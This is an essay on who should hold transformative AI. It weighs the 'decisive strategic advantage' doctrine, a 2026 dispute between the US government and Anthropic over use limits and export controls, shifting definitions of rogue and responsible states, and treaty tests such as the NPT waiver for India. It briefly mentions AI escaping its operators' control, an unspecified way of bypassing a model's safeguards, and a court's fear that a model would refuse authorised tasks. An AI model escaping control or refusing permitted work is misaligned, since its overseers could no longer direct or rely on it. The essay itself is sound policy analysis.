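# Rogue states, responsible states and who should control transformative AI

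## The question and the argument behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economic and military power as much as the industrial revolution did. If it comes, someone will decide what it does and who may use it, and many writers on AI policy assume that a particular kind of government should make those decisions. Officials and scholars have long called a state "rogue" if they think it rejects the basic rules of international conduct, and "responsible" if they think it keeps those rules and so seems fit to hold dangerous technology. People dispute the criteria for both labels and whether the labels should settle who leads in AI.

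Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, together with the chips and data centres needed to train and run them. Governments can already buy, regulate and withhold frontier AI, whereas transformative AI is what it may become in the future. The holder of an AI system is the government, firm or other body that can decide what the system does and who else may use it. A decisive lead is an advantage large enough that whoever has it could impose their will on all rivals.

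Researchers call such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how those who believe in it expect it to arise. AI systems would take over most of the work of AI research, so human experts would no longer limit the pace of progress. A small lead would then grow, because the leader would have better systems to build the next ones with. The leader would use these systems for cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and very large drone swarms. At some point it could neutralise its rivals with little harm to itself, or threaten to, and force them to stop their AI programmes.

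Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine, and many experts reject it. Some expect AI to advance just as fast but to escape its operators' control, so it would matter very little who holds it. Others expect AI to replace a great deal of human labour without upsetting the military balance, which would leave the leader rich but without military supremacy. The debate over trustworthy holders therefore starts from the large assumption that a very powerful system will do what its holder wants.

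### Four powers within "control"

People who ask who should control AI may mean any of four powers: building a system, owning it, directing its use, and denying it to others. A single government could hold all four. In the United States in 2026 they were divided, and a dispute between the government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed how.

Anthropic builds its models and its investors own the company, but its dispute with the Pentagon began over who could decide how the models were used. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use any AI model it bought "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic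 a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work.

Over the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled on a designation under a different rule and sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make the model refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Neither side had full control, since the Pentagon could drop the model but had not obtained it on its own terms, and Anthropic could keep its limits but lost the military as a customer.

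Denial worked differently. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that govern what may leave the country, to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees. To comply, it switched both models off for everyone. The company believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but it called the flaw narrow and said the capability was widely available elsewhere. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export-control authority of this kind.

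The government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release. The government had neither built nor bought Anthropic, but it decided within an evening who in the world could use the company's best products. By the definition above, the company and the government were each a partial holder.

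That episode also bears on proposals for public ownership. In May two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. Export controls already give a state formidable power as a regulator. Ownership would add the profits and the right to appoint managers. It would also remove a private company's ability to refuse a contract, and the quarrel over command became public only because a company could refuse.

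### A state and its government

The state is the lasting institution, with its constitution, courts, army and treaty obligations, and the government is the group of people now running it. The difference matters here because a decisive lead in transformative AI might outlast the people who won it. For most other purposes, it does no harm to treat the two as one, as everyday speech does ("Washington wants", "Beijing fears").

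American policy on AI chips shows how much one state's approach to the same rival can change between governments. In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips, reasoning that the United States had to slow China down. The Trump administration still spoke of a race with China but changed the strategy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, the administration's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

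*All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post on how to distribute power over AI, credits the survival of the United States over 250 years to its system of checks and balances, not to the virtue of its presidents. On that view, an outsider who trusts a state relies mainly on the courts, legislatures, elections, officials and law that can stop its head of government, and less on the character of the current leader.

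How much weight to give a country's current leaders, compared with its constitution's record, depends on how the lead unfolds. A lead of ten years would span at least two American presidential elections, so anyone who wants the United States to hold it is also trusting governments that have not yet been elected. Elections can replace a careful president as well as a reckless one. In a one-party state, outsiders usually find it harder to predict the successor, and voters have no say in the choice. But if the lead became decisive within months and its holder used it to fix the terms of world order permanently, the people in office that year would matter more than the constitution's long record, because they would set those terms.

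### The argument in three premises

In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described two possible futures in the *Washington Post*. Either the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits, or authoritarian governments use AI to entrench and extend their power. Altman (2024) wrote in *Who will control the future of AI?* that "there is no third option". Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, said more plainly in a February 2025 interview that the United States had to win so that "a democracy wins the race for these frontier technologies, not an authoritarian state". Coggins (2025) reported the interview in *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a related case for a coalition of democracies.

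Neither Altman nor Rice sets the reasoning out in steps. It appears to need three premises:

1. Some state will hold transformative AI.
2. States differ in how far others can trust them with it, and observers can know the difference in advance.
3. The trustworthy states would stay trustworthy once they held a decisive lead.

From these it is supposed to follow that a responsible state should get there first.

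The premise that a state will hold transformative AI is uncertain. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI company could itself gain unprecedented power. The top companies are now within a few months of one another, but rapid self-reinforcing progress in AI research could end that parity. Anthropic obeyed the June order the same day, which is some evidence against Cotra's argument. However, Anthropic still needed courts, customers and a stock-market listing, and a company with a decisive lead might need none of these.

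It is also unclear whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do). Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention general AI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading applications through industry. The country's latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards general AI. Published plans are weak evidence about a secretive government, and several heads of Chinese AI companies have said that they do want general AI. Still, if Transformer's reading is right, building it first is less urgent. The article also notes that the idea of a race has been useful to those who invoke it. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, for example, mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. This usefulness doesn't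 make the argument false, but it is a reason to check the premises with some care.

Rice has given a specific reason for the premise about trustworthiness. In an interview for Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies*, she said that mistakes with AI will happen somewhere, and that she would rather they happened in a democracy, where congressional hearings and investigative reporters would expose them. She expects China to conceal its mistakes, as she says it did with COVID. A citizen of neither country asked for the missing justification in an online forum post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* Respondents gave the same reason, pointing to the press, the judiciary and voters who can change course every four years. One disagreed and expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally.

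Rice's reason is good but limited. Openness helps people find errors, but it does less to protect foreigners from a policy that the government pursues deliberately and openly. Democracies also do not always work in the open. One of the forum replies that favoured the United States conceded an exception, the Manhattan Project, in which the country built the atomic bomb in secret.

### If the line blurs, and if it does not

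Some observers now think the distinction between responsible and rogue states is breaking down, and Stephen Walt and Robert Kagan, two American writers on foreign policy, have made that charge against their own country. The claim could mean several things, each of which threatens the premise about trustworthiness. States might be growing alike in their conduct. They might differ as much as ever but be labelled according to alliances, so that "responsible" comes to mean "friendly" and is a poor guide to behaviour. Or a state's conduct might change so much from one government to the next that a sound judgement today is out of date before any state gains a lead.

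None of this shows that all states are equally dangerous. The argument needs only a ranking of states, not a sharp line between them, but the gap in danger between the states has to be large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a race. Suppose the chance that state A would abuse a decisive lead is *a*, the chance that state B would is *b*, and racing raises by *d* the chance that A gets the lead instead of B. Racing then lowers the overall chance of abuse by *d* × (*b* − *a*).

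The following numbers are invented for illustration. With *a* at 10 per cent, *b* at 50 per cent and *d* at 20 percentage points, racing cuts the chance of abuse by 8 points. If A's recent conduct persuades an observer to raise *a* to 40 per cent, the cut shrinks to 2 points. If racing also adds 3 points to the chance of an equally bad accident, because it leaves less time for testing, it is worthwhile on the first estimate but not on the second, even though A is still the better of the two. Someone who puts *b* at 90 per cent can accept the higher figure for *a* and still consistently favour racing, because the cut is then 10 points. Much of the disagreement over American and Chinese leadership is about the size of the gap between *a* and *b*.

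The value of *d* is just as suspect. One forum reply observes that people rarely choose between American AI and Chinese AI. The choice is more often between China getting there 6 to 12 months after the United States and getting there 3 to 6 months after. That difference could matter enormously if a few months are enough for a decisive lead, but otherwise a good deal of racing achieves very little.

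The premise that trustworthy states would stay trustworthy could fail even if the line between responsible and rogue states were perfectly sharp. The quantity *a* is the chance of abuse by a state that has a decisive lead, but every present government built its record without one. A government may keep its word to a weaker neighbour on principle, or it may do so because allies would otherwise desert it, rivals would retaliate, or its own courts and voters would object. A decisive lead removes rivals' power to retaliate more or less by definition, and it makes losing allies easier to bear. Its effect on courts and voters is uncertain. Amadori and colleagues say it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could stay internally stable. A government that can use AI for work that once required soldiers, officials and taxpayers has less reason to seek their consent.

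A state's clean record might show good character, or only that the state has had to answer to others. The record is a fair guide to what the state would do with a decisive lead if its restraint rests on habits and institutions that would survive that lead, but not if it rests mainly on the presence of people able to say no. A holder that builds, owns, commands and denies can act without anyone else's agreement, so it matters how these four powers are divided. In 2026 a company could refuse the Pentagon's terms and a judge could rule against the Pentagon, though the result was untidy. *All Watched Over* argues that people have to build and deploy AI in a way that distributes power like this from the start, and doubts that a centralised project would restore that distribution afterwards.

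## What makes a state a rogue state

The case for racing to a decisive lead assumes that observers can tell in advance which governments would abuse that lead. "Rogue state" is the best-known label for such a government, though international law does not define it. American officials gave the term most of its present meaning between the end of the Cold War and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They used it to decide which governments to keep away from dangerous weapons, a purpose close to the one at issue with AI.

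### From "backlash states" to the axis of evil

Before the 1990s, a few scholars used "rogue" for a state that mistreated its own inhabitants, according to Rotberg (2007), in *Repressive, Aggressive, and Rogue Nation-States*. The emphasis then moved to conduct abroad. Homolar (2011), in *Rebels without a conscience*, traces the change to American defence policymakers, who could no longer use the Soviet Union as the main justification for their budgets. At first they described uncertainty itself as the threat. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1993–4 gave them a more specific threat, small and supposedly irrational states that might use weapons of mass destruction. At the end of the decade, American defence spending was almost as high as the Cold War average. Homolar accepts that these states may have been a real danger, but seeks to explain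 why Washington treated them as the main one.

Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, gave an influential early statement of the idea in *Confronting Backlash States* (1994). He named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya, and accused them of assaulting the basic values of the family of nations: democracy, the market economy, collective security and the peaceful settlement of disputes. From the start, then, the category covered both how a country runs itself and how it treats its neighbours. Lake wanted the United States to contain these regimes and eventually transform them. Madeleine Albright, later secretary of state, went further and said that their "sole purpose" was to destroy the international system.

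On 19 June 2000 Albright announced in a radio interview that the same countries were now "states of concern". The reasons she gave, as the Acronym Institute reported them, were much the same as before: terrorism, missiles and a desire to disrupt the international system. Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, told the *Washington Post* that the category "has outlived its usefulness" but that policy had not changed (Mufson, 2000, *U.S. Drops Term 'Rogue State'*). The Mail & Guardian's *USA drops “rogue state” classification* (2000) reported that Boucher also said a single description no longer fitted all the countries, and that Libya welcomed the decision. The timing suggests that diplomacy was part of the reason for the change. On the same day, the State Department released the details of an easing of sanctions on North Korea (U.S. Department of State, 2000, *Daily Press Briefing*). The administration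 wanted to negotiate with some of these governments, and it had become awkward to keep using a label that implied negotiation was impossible.

George W. Bush's administration brought the term back, and in January 2002 Bush called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil". The fullest official definition followed that September in the National Security Strategy. Its fifth chapter, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, lists five attributes that rogue states share:

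- They brutalise their own people and squander national resources for their rulers' gain.
- They disregard international law, threaten their neighbours and violate treaties they have joined.
- They are determined to acquire weapons of mass destruction, "along with other advanced military technology", to threaten or attack others.
- They sponsor terrorism.
- They reject basic human values and hate the United States.

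The third attribute is broad enough to cover military AI. The chapter does not explain how to measure the five attributes or whether a state must have all of them. The last attribute also introduces a bias, since a brutal government on good terms with Washington would not have it.

The label had serious consequences. The White House reasoned that deterrence was less likely to work against leaders willing to risk their people's lives, and concluded that the United States might have to strike before an attack was visibly imminent. It called this pre-emption, but the policy also allowed preventive war, started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Six months afterwards, the United States invaded Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq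 did have a record of aggression, but that record was a poor guide to what weapons it had in 2003.

### Rawls's outlaw states

The American philosopher John Rawls drew a similar line in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) without referring to any one country's enemies. He argued that free and decent societies could accept certain principles for dealing with one another, including keeping treaties, leaving other peoples alone, fighting only in self-defence and honouring a short list of human rights. He used the term "outlaw state" for a regime that refuses to comply with such principles, and in particular one that considers its own interests reason enough to go to war.

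Rawls counted only some undemocratic states as outlaws. He thought liberal peoples should tolerate "decent" peoples, who have no competitive elections but respect basic rights, consult their members and do not attack others. A peaceful ruler who respects human rights but denies the population any political voice is not an outlaw either. Rawls's distinction therefore differs from the one Sam Altman and Condoleezza Rice draw between democratic and authoritarian control of AI. He would count some undemocratic governments as acceptable members of international society, though he never considered whether anyone should trust them with a decisive lead.

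Rawls wrote that as long as outlaw states exist, other peoples need to keep some nuclear weapons to hold them at bay and to stop them from getting such weapons themselves. That is close to the view that responsible states may hold a dangerous technology to keep it from rogue ones. But Rawls did not think that democracy guaranteed good behaviour. He criticised the United States for helping to overthrow elected or popular governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, and noted that it had done so without the public's knowledge. He also counted great powers among history's outlaws, including Habsburg and French monarchies that tried to dominate Europe.

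Rotberg, by contrast, excludes great powers from the category. He defines a rogue as a state that is both highly repressive at home and aggressive abroad, and proposes scoring aggression by arms and drug trafficking, support for terrorism, pursuit of weapons of mass destruction and recent cross-border attacks. Of the ten countries in his book, only North Korea, Syria and Belarus qualify as rogues. He writes that China may deserve to be assessed as a repressor and potential aggressor, yet "it is a big power and thus cannot be defined as a rogue". He reasons that China, Russia and the United States define world order through their vetoes in the UN Security Council.

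This exemption makes the word useless for deciding who should hold transformative AI, because the leading candidates are great powers. American export law makes no such exception and puts China and Russia on the same arms-embargo list as Iran. Rawls's definition can at least apply to any state, but it depends on what a regime would regard as a sufficient reason for war, which outsiders usually have to infer from what the regime has already done.

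### Three readings and the states on the list

These definitions combine three ideas. On the conduct reading, a state is rogue because of what it does abroad. On the regime reading, it is rogue because of how its rulers govern, regardless of what they do abroad. On the hostility reading, it is rogue because it opposes the leading power, and the other charges mostly serve to justify the label. The three readings often lead to the same conclusion about a particular state, so the useful cases are those where their conclusions differ.

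The US government never adopted a formal list of rogue states. The Japan Times' *Suddenly no more rogues* (2000) names seven countries to which the US government applied the term: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. At the time, the State Department designated the same seven as sponsors of terrorism. The terrorism list is therefore a reasonable, if imperfect, record of which states counted as rogues, and it also covers the 1980s, before "rogue state" became a common term.

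Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds. In 1982, in the middle of that war, the United States took Iraq off the terrorism list. Noel Koch, a Pentagon official responsible for counter-terrorism at the time, later said the real reason was to help Iraq against Iran. In July 1985 President Reagan denounced Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua as "outlaw states", but not Iraq. Iraq returned to the terrorism list in 1990, after it invaded Kuwait. By 2002 the White House was citing the chemical attacks of the 1980s as evidence of what kind of state Iraq was. Saddam Hussein ruled throughout, and his conduct was appalling both before and after 1990, but he became an enemy of the United States only when he attacked a country whose security and oil mattered to it.

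Libya is better evidence for the conduct reading. Its agents had bombed civilian targets in the 1980s, and in December 2003 it promised to eliminate its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. By January 2005 the US Congressional Research Service (2005) no longer counted it as a state of proliferation concern, and in 2006 the United States removed it from the terrorism list. Muammar Gaddafi was still a dictator, so under the regime reading Libya should have stayed on the list. But Libya's conduct and its relations with Washington improved together, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

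Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 2004 A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in its weapons programme, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of them on the American list. Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day, and a few months later the United States made Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally" because it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. Khan said that his government had not authorised the sales, and outsiders still disagree about how much the army knew. Washington had earlier imposed sanctions on Pakistan over its own bomb, but it never put Pakistan on the list, although few events fit the White House's worry about global trade in such weapons as well as Khan's exports. In *Defining the Rogue State*, Rose (2011) starts from this kind of double standard and asks why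 the United States, Israel and Pakistan are not rogues if the test is breaking international norms.

**Cuba** is the reverse case. It had no weapons of mass destruction but still received the label, as Robert Litwak, who worked on weapons proliferation for Clinton's National Security Council, points out. Syria had such weapons, but officials often left it out because they needed it for Middle East peace talks (Bean, *Addressing the Proliferation Threat from "Rogue States"*). The American government did accuse Cuba of pursuing biological weapons, in a report described by the Arms Control Association, but only long after Lake had named the country. Cuba had once sent troops and weapons to foreign wars, but by 1994 it had lost its Soviet subsidies and had done little of the kind for several years. Its one-party system fits the view that the label depends on the type of regime, but that same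 year the United States lifted its trade embargo on Vietnam, another one-party communist state.

More recent changes in Cuba's status had little to do with Cuban conduct. President Obama took the country off the terrorism list in 2015, and President Trump put it back in January 2021. President Biden moved to take it off again on 14 January 2025, and Trump reversed the decision six days later.

| Case | Serious misconduct abroad | Repressive or unelected rulers | Hostile to the United States | On the list |
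|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1982–89 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Iraq, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Libya, before 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Libya, after 2006 | Little | Yes | No | No |
| Pakistan, 2004 | Yes, though the government's part is disputed | Yes | No | No |
| Cuba, mid-1990s | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hostility reading fits all six cases, while the conduct and regime readings each fit three. The six cases were chosen because they are awkward, so they do not prove a general rule. The result is also somewhat circular, because hostility is partly an effect of being listed. A government that the United States sanctions and denounces will usually become hostile if it was not already.

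Hostility alone is also not enough to make a state a rogue. Bolivia expelled the American ambassador in 2008, and Washington did not respond by calling it a sponsor of terrorism. China and Russia have been far more capable opponents than Cuba, but officials seldom called them rogues. The label mostly went to states that opposed the United States, were much weaker than it, and had some record of violence or of seeking weapons. Friendship with the United States protected states that had done as much or worse.

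### Whether rogue states fought more than others

A label chosen for political reasons could still identify dangerous states. The American political scientists Mary Caprioli and Peter Trumbore tested this with data on militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

Caprioli and Trumbore (2005), in *Rhetoric versus Reality*, identified the states that policymakers had consistently described as rogues since 1980 and added others that met the objective criteria officials gave for the label. They found that, up to 2001, these states were no more likely than all other states to become involved in disputes, to start the military action, or to use force first.

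This result counts against officials' claims that such states were unusually aggressive, but the study has limits. The group was small, which can make a real difference hard to detect. The result is also an average, which can conceal one very aggressive member such as Iraq. Sanctions, American patrols and the threat of retaliation may have restrained some of these states, so the policy that the study calls into question may have helped produce its result. Terrorism and secret weapons programmes, which worried officials most, would not necessarily count as disputes between armed forces.

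*Identifying 'Rogue' States and Testing their Interstate Conflict Behavior* (Caprioli and Trumbore, 2003) replaced the official criteria with domestic ones and got a different result. It defined a rogue state by inequality between men and women, discrimination against ethnic groups, and state repression. It then used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no event changes with several factors, to test whether such states were more likely to use force first in a dispute. The paper belongs to a body of research that links inequality and repression at home to greater violence abroad.

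Caprioli and Trumbore (2006), in *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001*, built a fuller index from ethnic and gender discrimination and from abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. States that scored badly were more likely than others to become involved in militarised disputes, and in violent ones specifically. Averaged over the period, Sweden had the best score and Iran the worst. According to Rotberg, a later chapter by Caprioli and Trumbore found that these states were also more likely to sponsor terrorism and to seek or possess weapons of mass destruction. Mitchell and Trumbore, in *Rogue states and territorial disputes*, found that such states made more claims on other countries' territory. The chance of a claim rose by as much as 500 per cent with a state's rogue score, but new territorial claims are rare, so the chance in any given year can still be low.

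Both definitions include Iran, but they don't cover all the same states. A government's treatment of its own people helped somewhat to predict how it would behave abroad, while these tests found little or no sign that the official label did. This modestly supports the view that transformative AI would be better in the hands of a state that respects rights at home, and gives much weaker support to sorting states by whether Washington has called them rogues.

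The domestic measure is also an unreliable guide to any single country. Rotberg objects that many repressive governments leave their neighbours alone, and gives Equatorial Guinea as an example. He also finds the index too narrow and too dependent on data that others collected for different purposes. His own proposed scoring would only partly solve the data problem, because the worst governments hide the most information.

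These studies also cannot show how a state would behave with a decisive lead, because almost all the states in the data faced others that could retaliate.

### Whether the label only records power

In 1999 the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that many countries saw the United States as becoming "the rogue superpower". Scholars at a 1997 Harvard conference had told him that elites in countries with at least two-thirds of the world's population, including China, Russia and India, regarded the United States as the greatest external threat to their societies. Most of these elites feared interference with their autonomy more than invasion. The scholars' accounts are weaker evidence than a survey, but they show that the label could easily be applied to the United States too.

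The linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky argued in *Rogue States* (2000) that the United States was itself a rogue state. He distinguished the term's use as propaganda against assorted enemies from its literal use for states that do not consider themselves bound by international norms. He expected the most powerful states to be rogue in the literal sense unless they were restrained from within, since nobody outside could restrain them. One of his main examples was Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels there and mining its harbours. The American government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on states to respect it.

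The philosopher Jacques Derrida went further in *Rogues* (2003), arguing that every sovereign state is something of a rogue because sovereignty, as he understood it, always includes the power to set the rules aside. He thought the states strong enough to denounce others were the worst offenders. He concluded that if all states are rogues, the term no longer distinguishes between them. Rotberg thinks the Security Council veto puts the great powers beyond the label, but Derrida counts it as part of the evidence that they are rogues.

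The usual reply is that biased use does not make a criterion empty. If a town's police arrest only the mayor's opponents for theft, the arrest record is a worthless guide to who steals, but theft still means something and an honest observer can look for it. Chomsky's own argument depends on this reply, because he can call the United States a rogue in the literal sense only if breaking international norms is a fact about a state's conduct, whoever is complaining. The objection that Pakistan escaped the list depends on it too, since it makes sense only if Pakistan had met some standard. Rotberg's scheme shows that a fixed test can produce different names from Washington's, because Belarus qualifies and was never one of the seven. The reply works less well against Derrida, though his argument has its own weakness. It treats invading a neighbour and ignoring a trade ruling as differing only in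 degree, but anyone choosing who should hold a dangerous technology would want to know the degree.

A consistent criterion can still be badly chosen. In *Rogue America*, a monograph for the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Samuels, an Air Force colonel, defined a rogue as a state that is isolated, dedicated to the rule of force, oppressive at home, contemptuous of international law and threatening to other countries' security. He applied this definition to American history and concluded that the United States was not a rogue. Including isolation makes that conclusion easier to reach, because a superpower with dozens of allies is never isolated, however it behaves. The Washington Institute's *Classifying Evil*, a defence of the Bush administration's language, argues that words such as "rogue" are valuable because they help to mobilise democratic publics against states that seek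 banned weapons. That may be true, but a word can mobilise the public without classifying states accurately, and the Iraq war showed the risk of confusing the two.

Litwak takes a position between the critics and the defenders. He told Bean that the label is "quintessentially political" and that officials applied it inconsistently, but he regarded the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea as serious dangers. He proposed judging each government by its intentions instead of its type. The eight countries that had nuclear weapons by then included democracies and dictatorships, and their motives for acquiring them ranged from national prestige to fear of a neighbour. Removing a bad regime may therefore not remove the danger, in his view. In Iraq, for example, a government that replaced Saddam Hussein might still want nuclear weapons if Iran obtained them.

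A state's intentions are harder to observe than its elections or troop movements, and they change in response to what other states do. Litwak therefore thought that threats against Iran and North Korea would fail unless the United States also credibly promised not to overthrow governments that changed their behaviour. A regime that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to disarm. The same reasoning would apply to a government that saw a rival approaching a decisive lead in AI and expected to be at that rival's mercy. It might turn to sabotage, secrecy or a crash programme of its own, and so start behaving like the rogue state its rival already believed it to be.

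## What makes a state responsible under international agreements

International law defines neither a responsible state nor a rogue one. But several agreements set tests for which states may join an organisation, keep a weapon or buy one. A status test depends on a fact about the state's position, such as the date of its first nuclear explosion. A promise test depends on what the state undertakes to do, and a conduct test depends on what it has done or seems likely to do. Official language often suggests a judgement of the state's character even where the rule involves no such judgement.

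### Peace-loving states, early testers and arms buyers

Article 4 of the UN Charter (1945) opens membership to "all other peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and that the UN judges able and willing to meet them. The word "other" implies that the founding members already qualified. The great powers had mainly limited invitations to the founding conference to countries that had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March 1945. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that members could not impose conditions beyond those in Article 4, so a member could not withhold its vote for one applicant until its own allies were also admitted. Members kept bargaining anyway, and in December 1955 they admitted sixteen states as a package, including Franco's Spain and communist Albania. North Korea joined in 1991. The UN may expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's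 principles, but only if the Security Council recommends it, and any of the five permanent members can veto that recommendation. No state has ever been expelled, so in practice states are held to Article 4's conditions only when they join.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it bars its other members from acquiring one. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested by then. The definition does not consider how a country governs itself or treats its neighbours. Officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson distrusted China so much that they discussed destroying its nuclear sites before its first test in October 1964, yet the treaty gives China the same standing as Britain. The five promise not to pass on nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good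 faith towards disarmament, but they keep their status whether or not they do so. The cutoff date did have practical advantages, since nobody could dispute it and no country could qualify later by testing.

Under the Arms Trade Treaty (2013), an exporter must judge each transfer of conventional weapons separately. Article 6 forbids a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo, or one where the exporter knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the arms could help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime, and whether safeguards could reduce the risk. If an "overriding" risk remains, the exporter must refuse. This conduct test is more precise than a general verdict on the buyer, because a government that can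 safely be sold patrol boats might still misuse bombs.

The Arms Trade Treaty's weakness is that the selling state assesses its own customer. Britain had a similar national test, and in 2019 England's Court of Appeal found that ministers had licensed arms sales to Saudi Arabia without deciding whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken humanitarian law in Yemen. The ministers then made the assessment, described the possible violations as isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in 2020. Membership of the treaty is also a poor guide to conduct. The United States signed it but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party, and China joined in 2020.

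The UN's norms for cyberspace come closest to a definition of responsible behaviour that applies to every state. In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary "norms of responsible state behaviour". Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or attack its computer emergency response teams. They should also respect human rights online, report software vulnerabilities and respond to requests for help from states under attack. Whether a country complies does not depend on its alliances or form of government.

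In December of the same year, hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denied involvement. The attack didn't change Russia's standing under the norms, because they give states no status that can be withdrawn and no body rules on whether a state has broken them. Other governments could still use the agreed terms of the norms to accuse Russia.

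### The exception for India

India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and exploded a nuclear device in 1974. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, the explosion broke India's commitments to Canada and the United States to use nuclear trade with them only for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules for nuclear exports. In 1992 the group made most nuclear trade with non-nuclear-weapon states conditional on international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The treaty recognizes only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India fell under this rule. It would not open its weapons sites to inspection and was therefore barred from most nuclear trade.

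In July 2005 President Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to work for an exemption. The group, by then 45 countries, granted it in September 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had done or promised in return:

- It would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
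- It would sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, for those civilian facilities.
- It would not transfer technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can yield bomb material, to states without it.
- It would maintain effective export controls and follow the group's own guidelines.
- It would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

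India did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admit inspectors to its weapons sites or stop making bomb material in the meantime.

India's government also appealed to the country's record. The day before the decision, Mukherjee (2008) claimed an "impeccable non-proliferation record" in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*. The claim is fair if it means that India had not spread weapons technology, in obvious contrast to A. Q. Khan's sales from Pakistan. But it is hard to reconcile with 1974, when India misused nuclear imports. Because the waiver allowed India to buy, its unreliability as a buyer was more relevant than its care as a seller.

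Supporters of the waiver thought it better to bring India partly into the system than to leave it outside. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, called it a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". More Indian reactors came under inspection and India agreed to follow the suppliers' export rules, both of which were real gains. But the Arms Control Association judged the additional protocol largely symbolic, because inspectors would still be unable to enter India's weapons sector.

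Critics thought the exception for India weakened the rule for other states. Kimball, in *Unfinished Business for the NSG*, argued that it made the policy of reserving nuclear trade for states that meet global standards less credible. He also expected it to directly help India's weapons programme, because with imported fuel for its power stations, India would no longer have to sacrifice electricity to make weapons-grade plutonium. Srivastava (2019), in *NSG Waiver for India*, reports a fear that other nuclear aspirants would seek the same treatment, and critics quoted by Warburg (2012) thought the exception would weaken efforts to stop Iran and North Korea. China agreed around 2010 to sell Pakistan two more reactors, but it justified the sale by citing an agreement made before it joined the suppliers' group, so this is only weak evidence that the Indian exception set a precedent.

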